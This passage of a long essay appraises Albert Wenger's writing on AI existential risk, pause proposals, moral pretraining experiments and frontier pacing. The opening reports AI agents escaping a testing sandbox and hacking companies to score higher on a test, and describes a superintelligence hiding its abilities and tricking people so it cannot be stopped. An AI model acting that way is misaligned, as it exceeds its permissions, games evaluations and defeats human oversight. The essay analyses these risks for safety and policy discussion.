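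He does explain why he thinks people couldn't just unplug the machine. By the time they discover that it is a superintelligence, it will have spread across many computers and built strong defences for them, perhaps by tricking people into helping with what they think is another project. An incident in July 2026 resembles the beginning of this story. OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents broke out because it helped with the goal they already had, much as Bostrom would expect. But people found out, and OpenAI paused its model training. Wenger's answer depends on a machine that can hide its abilities until it is too late to stop it,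 which these agents could not do.

### From "non zero" to caution

Wenger doesn't think extinction is certain. He believes there are "good chances" that a superintelligence would be benevolent, though he gives no reason. But he argues that people should proceed with caution whenever an existential risk has a "non zero likelihood", as an asteroid strike does.

That argument needs more than a non-zero likelihood, because almost anything has one. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction but delay new medicines, leading to 100,000 deaths. About eight billion people are alive. If the risk of extinction is one in ten, the precaution saves an expected 400 million lives. If the risk is one in a billion, it saves an expected four. It breaks even at a risk of one in 40,000. Someone who also counts future generations will still have a threshold, but a much lower one. If extinction would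 mean the loss of a thousand times as many lives, the threshold is one in 40 million.

Wenger probably puts the risk far above any of these thresholds, since "good chances" of a benevolent machine still leave a substantial chance of one that isn't benevolent. A risk that large would justify considerable caution. But the case for caution then depends on the size of the risk, and he never estimates it or says what evidence would change his mind.

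### The case against a pause

Two calls to stop training more powerful AI had just appeared. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called in an open letter for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Wenger calls this a "research moratorium", but the proposed pause covered the largest models and left most research alone. A week later, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every sale of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban.

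Wenger is glad that people are "ringing loud alarm bells" but thinks neither demand makes much sense. He argues that humanity has "shown no ability to globally coordinate" on other existential threats, including much more obvious ones. He also asks who would want to give governments so much power over computing infrastructure, such as GPU shipments.

"No ability" is too strong. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has ratified, countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals by roughly four fifths since the 1980s. Neither case transfers easily to AI, though. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while an AI lab has no harmless replacement for a stronger model. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is harder to tell from outside what models are being trained in a data center.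 The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to develop them.

The American government was already controlling some GPU shipments when Wenger wrote. It had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Export rules are much less intrusive than the worldwide tracking Yudkowsky wanted, so the worry about government power is still reasonable. But that worry is about how far controls should go, and Wenger writes as if there were none yet.

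In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that each was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to pause, not for a pause itself. They also conceded part of Wenger's first objection, since they said that the world lacks those means today.

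In September, the state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws went further. A statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) gives their call for the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Other major developers backed him, but policymakers showed little consensus, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

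Like Wenger, Amodei opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and because AI has great benefits. He instead proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI.

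Anthropic has started with a weak version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

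Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He is right that 14 days is a small delay. Over six generations of models, the number in his example, the waits would add up to 12 weeks, less than half of what the 2023 letter asked for. The actual delay could be shorter, since older models can keep helping with research during each wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days is a more serious proposal, since it would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations.

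Governments have agreed only on steps short of a pause. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Wenger's prediction that states would not coordinate on a pause has therefore held for more than three and a half years. But it doesn't show that weaker forms of coordination are hopeless, and he never considers them.

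### A superintelligence raised on moral reasoning

Wenger's first priority is "well funded efforts to create a benign superintelligence". He thinks only governments can easily command the resources, although some of the richest people and companies might also make a difference. This fits badly with his second objection to a pause, because a government that owned a superintelligence would have far more power than one that tracked GPUs.

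He wants these efforts to reverse the usual order of training, in which developers train a model on the web, with everything good and bad in it, and then try to restrain it with RLHF. Wenger compares this to letting a child grow up without moral guidance and expecting a well-behaved adult because somebody occasionally told the child they did something wrong. He proposes that developers create a large corpus of moral reasoning, with help from existing models, and train the superintelligence on it before exposing it to "all the world's output".

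In RLHF, a model can get high ratings without learning why people prefer some answers to others. Wenger's scheme would instead train the model to predict text that gives those reasons, before it has learned any competing habits.

One weakness of the comparison with a child is that children learn to talk, reason and behave at the same time and from the same people. A model that starts with a moral corpus would have to learn language from it too, so the corpus would have to be very large, and the web text that followed would still be much larger. It may make more sense to teach morals alongside everything else, as the closest experiments do.

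### What the experiments found

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also take inspiration from how children learn. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data. In some versions, another model had rewritten harmful passages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into refusals of harmful requests, or turned those refusals into educational articles about ethics. Because even harmless extra training tends to weaken good behavior, Maini and colleagues then trained each model on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

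| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Moral education helped less than refusals did (5.1 points against 8.5), although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. The model trained only on safe text did worst. This doesn't refute Wenger, who would expose his model to the rest of the world later, but it suggests that sheltering a model for long is risky.

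In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up behavior from text about AI in their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and gave some of them an extra 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that no document had covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had received the same later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates still differed, at 34% and 9%.

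This supports the idea of a moral corpus, but not putting it first. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training. After later training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw such documents throughout, though it saw only about a tenth as many of them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Wenger's proposal in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and got a different result. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had a model comment on about 10% of the training documents based on it. The comments were in the first person and averaged 53 tokens. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments from the start, and another with the same comments only in the final stage. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training,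 the model trained on them from the start chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the other. With a smaller model and less data, the gap was only about 4 points, so teaching values early may matter more as models grow.

The early lessons also persisted in a direct test. Minder and colleagues removed from the later training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never did. But late teaching worked at least as well as early teaching at making a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

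In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found no single best time. They began adding safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of training and used only safe text until then. When the models generated text in the usual way, starting after 20% or 60% tended to work best. Starting at 0% worked best with a method that discards continuations the model itself predicts to be harmful. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

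So Wenger was right that developers should put moral material into pretraining, and he said so well before these experiments. The evidence that the material must come early is mixed. It is strongest for judgment in unfamiliar situations, which is what one would most want from a superintelligence. None of the experiments put a moral corpus before all other training data, and all used models far smaller than the leading ones.

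Later training can also undo the effects of early training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the values weakened in all of them, although the models taught those values early still did better than the others. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought it back to about 2%. Values taught early seem to need regular reinforcement, and a superintelligence that went on learning by itself would have to choose to keep reinforcing them.

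A model can also learn what a good AI would choose in a story without choosing it when something is at stake. Tice et al. and Minder et al. measured which written option a model preferred, not how it acted in such situations. Tice et al. say their models were too weak for tests of real sabotage or of pretending to be good during training.

Somebody then has to choose the corpus, and that choice carries a lot of influence. The constitution that Minder and colleagues wrote changed which values came first. Models trained on the comments early ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. Wenger calls the content of the corpus "a key challenge" and proposes the humanism of his book, but governments that paid for a superintelligence might well prefer something else.

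In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says he thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily, whether or not a machine ever goes rogue. That danger would remain even if the corpus worked perfectly. He also warns that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Wenger's publicly funded effort would be one more competitor in the race, and he doesn't explain how a benign superintelligence would protect people from a hostile one built by somebody else.

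### Animals, people and neohumans

To explain what the corpus should contain, Wenger quotes a long passage from his book on his old question of what a superintelligence would learn from people's behavior. He thinks it would learn little good. In his view, people neglect critical inquiry and treat other species badly, above all in industrial meat production, a problem he hopes lab-grown and plant-based meat will solve. They have also used biological differences to justify discrimination against one another. He thinks overcoming this discrimination would set a crucial example for machines, which won't share human biology at all.

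The worry about animals has an obvious logic, since humans would be to a superintelligence roughly what pigs are to humans. But a machine that learns how people treat pigs doesn't have to adopt their attitude, and it would also read the many people who condemn factory farming. The results of Tice and colleagues are mildly encouraging. Removing most text about AI, including stories of evil machines, lowered the rate of bad choices only to 31%, while adding good examples and leaving the bad ones in lowered it much further. However, they studied examples of how AIs behave, and examples of how people treat animals may work differently.

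Wenger also fears that people could accidentally create "a large class of new humans", fail to recognize them and mistreat them. He leaves open whether a machine needs emotions or consciousness to count as human, and expects that its emotions might be quite unlike ours. This concern is in tension with the rest of the post. If a superintelligence is a neohuman with human rights, unplugging it could be killing someone, and building one to protect humanity means creating a person for a job. Parents also shape their children's values, but they usually expect their children to become independent.

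### Hardening civilization

The second proposal is to prepare humanity for "an alien invasion", by which Wenger means existential threats of every kind. He wants more effort to prevent disasters, for example by detecting and deflecting asteroids, and to make civilization better able to survive extreme climate change, epidemics or nuclear war. His one concrete suggestion for this is to decentralize technology so that many more places can make chips, ideally at a much smaller scale.

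Chip production is concentrated. TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which has earthquakes and which China claims. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, which helps, but a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so small ones make little economic sense.

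More factories would help after an earthquake or a blockade, but it is much less clear that they would help against a superintelligence, which could use the extra chips too. They would also make a pause harder to enforce, because governments can control AI chips only while few companies can make them. Wenger doesn't want that control, so he may not mind, but his remedy for one existential threat would weaken a possible defence against another.

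The broader idea has gained support. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, which would leave society some time to adapt. But Wenger expects superintelligence sooner than people had thought, and hardening a civilization takes decades. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after his company's agents escaped that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. Wenger presents hardening as an alternative to slowing down, but it is a better argument for slowing down.

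### The argument about many models

At the end of the second post on Continuations, Wenger promised to argue that many widely available models need not make existential risk worse, but he never makes that argument. In the third post he applies his remedy only to manipulated content, and in the fourth he proposes decentralizing chip factories and doesn't return to the number of models.

Amodei offers the start of such an argument when he writes that AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. With many models of similar strength, no single one could easily overpower the rest. But more models also mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each independently had a 1% chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one of fifty would do so is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Having many models is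 safer only if the others can reliably contain a hostile one, which is hard to reconcile with Wenger's premise that nobody can stop a superintelligence once it has emerged.

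## The follow-up of mid-2023, readers' responses and Wenger's later views

Wenger returned to the subject on 26 June 2023, about three months after he began the series, in *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, a short post on Continuations. He asked how to warn people of extinction without the warning backfiring, and saw three dilemmas. If people sound the alarm and nothing terrible happens, others may dismiss the danger for years. Experts who care about present harms, such as algorithmic bias, may see talk of extinction as a distraction. And leading companies such as OpenAI may be using the danger to get governments to hold back their competitors.

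Wenger doesn't think anyone should keep silent. He recommends being measured and steadfast, "more like a marathon runner than a sprinter". He also recommends acknowledging other risks without being asked and watching for anti-competitive moves. But he thinks it's good that some people, such as Yudkowsky, are "vocally uncompromising", because they stretch the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as reasonable.

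In the fourth post, Wenger had rejected Yudkowsky's proposed ban on large training runs. That is consistent with his praise for Yudkowsky, because a demand that he considers unworkable may still make smaller measures look moderate. He wants the Overton window to move far enough for people to take existential risk seriously, which is well short of bombing data centers. But the praise fits badly with his worry about lost credibility. If nothing happens, Yudkowsky's warnings will look worst, and the public may not distinguish them from Wenger's more measured ones.

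### Whether warnings wear out

Wenger compares AI with the climate. People have correctly warned of global warming since the 1980s, but the oceans absorbed most of the heat, so little seemed to happen and later warnings became easier to ignore.

A quiet period is much weaker evidence against a warning that gave disaster a low probability in that period than against one that gave it a high probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade and that it has no chance of doing so. If the risk is the same every year, the first view implies a 96% chance of surviving the first three and a half years. After those years pass safely, this person's confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to 49%. If that view had instead given a 90% chance of extinction within those three and a half years, their confidence in it should fall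 to 9%.

The public doesn't seem to have tired of the warnings. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. This is an imperfect test of Wenger's worry, which was about years in which nothing alarming happens, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their testing environment only two months before Coxon resigned.

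Politicians have been harder to persuade. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington, and a month later Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Politicians may distrust chief executives who warn about a product while selling it, so their resistance need not be a response to false alarms.

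Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also find that messages about extinction have failed to keep the public mobilized, but they point to psychological barriers. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to them. They become more concerned when the message is about losing jobs, strained relationships or mental health. This supports Wenger's advice to talk about other risks as well, even for someone who cares only about extinction.

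### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

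This is good evidence about the public, but Wenger was mainly concerned about experts who "should be natural allies" and instead dismiss existential risk. Those experts can accept the result and still object to how institutions use their time, because a regulator who assigns an inspector to one problem has one fewer for the other, even if individuals can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence of what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

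Critics also blame talk of existential risk for the hype and investment around AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that such talk could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Wenger's series mostly avoids this, since he discusses structural risk before superintelligence and calls concern about it legitimate.

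Wenger is less conciliatory in ranking existential risk above present harms. He calls it the "high order bit", the leftmost digit of a binary number, which is worth more than all the others combined. He argues that people have to survive to fix anything else. But if existential risk outweighed everything else, work on present harms would have to wait as long as any such risk remained. The critics fear exactly this, and politely acknowledging their concerns won't resolve it.

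Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest that the two camps work on problems they share, an approach they call "critical bridging". This seems more promising than arguing about which problems matter most. For example, rules that force companies to disclose their training data could help one researcher look for bias and another look for dangerous knowledge.

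### Whether companies are pulling up the ladder

Wenger illustrates the third dilemma with Facebook, which he says accepted much privacy regulation because smaller companies would find it harder to comply. If compliance has a fixed cost of $10 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue at a company that earns $100 million and 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge against Amodei's plan for a frontier AI law, calling it regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), VandeHei and Allen took the companies' pleas for regulation as an honest admission that they don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted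 their column and added that the companies may just want to block new competitors.

The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and outside evaluators are fixed costs of the kind Wenger describes, although a newcomer would face them only once it got near the frontier. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly hurt the leaders by giving companies behind them time to catch up, so a firm that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

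In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks had asked a harder question in September: why do AI companies need the government's permission to slow down? They don't, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so a binding rule can achieve a slowdown that good intentions cannot. The question is still a fair test of the companies' sincerity, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait answers it only in small part.

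Anthropic also faced criticism from the opposite side. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

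Weak rules do little to keep competitors out, so the draft looks more like ordinary lobbying for lenient treatment than an attempt to block rivals. Someone following Wenger's advice to look out for anti-competitive moves would miss it. It is probably more useful to ask what each rule would prevent and whom it would burden, since a company may have selfish motives for a good proposal.

### Readers' responses

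Few responses from readers are known. The blog beSpacific excerpted the first post from Continuations without comment. *Competition and redistribution* (Donnelly, 2026) summarized and recommended a much later post by Wenger on the economics of AGI. These responses are too few to judge how readers received the series.

### Open models and the end of privacy

Wenger changed his position most clearly in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, published on Continuations on 15 November 2023. He rejects two camps. The first either dismisses the risks, as the investor Marc Andreessen does in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", or accepts the end of humanity for the sake of progress. The second wants regulation now, either to let a few supervised companies continue or to stop everything.

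In the second post, Wenger called for many models under their users' control and said little about what malicious users would do with them. He now cites research by Kevin Esvelt and others on how language models can widen access to pandemic viruses, and work by Jeffrey Ladish and others showing that someone can cheaply strip the safety training from an open-weight model. He calls this "a real problem" and writes that people like himself, who have favored innovation without permission, should admit it.

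Wenger still objects to giving governments the power to solve the problem. He argues that if only supervised companies may build strong models, governments have to suppress open ones, and later decide who can buy faster chips and use new algorithms. His alternative is a "post privacy world", where others would find out that someone is building a biological weapon in a basement before that person could release it. He thinks technological progress and privacy are incompatible because of entropy, which in his view means that the ability to destroy always grows faster than the ability to build.

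Entropy explains why things are easier to break than to make, since far more arrangements of their parts are broken than working. But this doesn't mean the ability to destroy always grows faster. Vaccines and sanitation, for example, have made most people much safer from infectious disease than they were a century ago.

Wenger denies that a world without privacy requires a powerful state, and recalls growing up in a small community where neighbors checked on anyone who hadn't left the house all day. But those neighbors didn't search basements for viruses, and they would have needed the police if they had found any. Wenger also wants aligned superintelligences to do part of the watching. Whoever ran them would know everything about everybody, which would give them at least as much power as controlling chip sales. He concedes that people would first need much better protection from the consequences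 of disclosure, and that the transition would take a long time.

For the short run, he proposes that companies disclose their training inputs, the cost of their training runs and which models power their services. He also repeats the second post's call for mandatory access for other people's software, and wants a temporary, voluntary moratorium on much larger open models.

The moratorium is a surprising proposal because Wenger had argued that humanity couldn't coordinate on a pause. He thinks it has a chance because few organizations have the resources to train such models. But few organizations could train anything larger than GPT-4 in March 2023 either, so his reason also weakens his case against the pause proposed then. And if only the developers of open models held back, the closed companies would extend their lead, concentrating power in the way he wants to avoid. No such restraint has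 lasted, as Mistral's release of a trillion-parameter model shows.

### From a moral corpus to labels

In the fourth post, Wenger wanted to train a superintelligence on a corpus of moral reasoning before anything else. Continuations' *Inner Alignment through Values-Based Pretraining* drops the requirement that moral reasoning come first. He now proposes using a classifier to label all pretraining text as good, bad or neutral, then training a new model on the text together with the labels. Examples of using knowledge to exploit or subjugate others would count as bad, and examples of using it to help others flourish would count as good. He offers grants from his Eutopia Foundation to credible projects that try this.

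Spreading the lessons throughout training makes sense, since later experiments found no consistent advantage in putting safety material first. But labels don't include reasons, which were the best part of Wenger's earlier plan. The closest experiment, by Minder and colleagues, used written comments instead of labels. A model also has to learn to predict the text labelled bad, so it may learn from the labels to tell good from bad without learning to prefer the good.

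Wenger thinks so small a set of values gives a "strikingly simple" answer to the question of whose values a model should learn, but it doesn't, because people would disagree about how to label an article on pig farming. By the standards of his book, the label should be "bad", because farmers use knowledge to subjugate another species. Many people would choose "neutral", or "good" because the farm feeds people, so any label the classifier assigns will reflect some people's values over others'.

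Developers have adopted the broader idea of teaching values in pretraining. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic now trains its models on many documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations. These documents show good conduct, so they resemble Wenger's original corpus more than his labels.

### Neohumans as co-authors

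The day after he proposed the labels, Wenger revealed in "Philosophy Mondays: Human-AI Collaboration" on Continuations that he had been writing his philosophy series with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote a rough draft of each post and asked Claude for improvements.

Wenger still held that machines with general intelligence would be human, but he defended this view more cautiously. He admitted that he might be wrong and that the machines might lack something essential. Even so, he would rather assume they were human than accidentally create "a large number of modern day slaves", and he hoped that cooperation would set a good example for a later superintelligence.

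This argument is stronger than deriving a machine's humanity from its use of knowledge, because it requires only some chance that machines matter morally. But it leaves out the harm of the opposite mistake, giving human rights to machines that feel nothing. The owner of such a machine could make a million copies of it and claim a million votes.

Wenger also asked Claude to define language, reality and knowledge. He liked the answers and took them as a sign that one human and one machine can develop "an aligned view". He conceded that his long drafts had shaped the conversation and that Claude would probably have answered differently without them. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of alignment, because a chatbot that adopts its user's outlook would also have agreed with him.

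### Jobs and the AGI economy

Wenger's views on work have changed little. In January 2024, on the Big Technology Podcast episode *Will AI Really Take Our Jobs?*, he argued that AI will definitely take jobs, while the journalist interviewing him thought people worried too much. They also discussed Wenger's five-year basic income experiment.

By March 2026 Wenger had built an economic model with Claude to support his remedy. In *Modeling The AGI Economy*, on Continuations, he argues that an economy with AGI needs both competition, so that cheaper production lowers prices, and redistribution, so that people whose work has lost its value can still buy things. The model divides households into ten groups with unequal amounts of capital. Machines take over a growing share of tasks over 40 periods, and richer households save more, so their capital grows faster.

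Redistribution takes the form of a negative income tax. Everyone pays a share t of their income y and receives the same share of the average income ȳ, which leaves them with (1 − t)y + tȳ. With a rate of 40% and an average income of 100, someone who earns 20 ends up with 52, and someone who earns 500 with 340.

| Scenario | Firms | Negative income tax | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | 2 | None | Output soars, but the poorest tenth can buy less |
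| Competition Only | 30 | None | Prices fall, but inequality keeps growing |
| Redistribution Only | 2 | 40% | Inequality shrinks, but prices stay high |
| AI Utopia | Competitive market | Moderate | Prices fall and the poorest tenth can buy more |

Wenger concludes that the model seems to support his intuition that competition and transfers are each insufficient alone. But much of that result follows from his and Claude's assumptions that markups are higher when there are fewer firms and that the rich save more. Those assumptions make competition lower prices and transfers reduce inequality almost by construction. He also says that transfers without competition effectively subsidize monopoly profits. That is too harsh, because the tax applies to all income, including those profits, and part of them goes to the poor.

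Wenger acknowledges the model's limits. He calls it "entirely vibe coded", meaning that Claude wrote the code, and asks readers to check it for errors. The model isn't calibrated for forecasting, and it leaves out jobs that survive because customers prefer a human, as they may in hotels and restaurants. It also treats the number of firms as a setting that the government can choose, and doesn't show how to get from two firms to thirty, which is the hard part of his policy.
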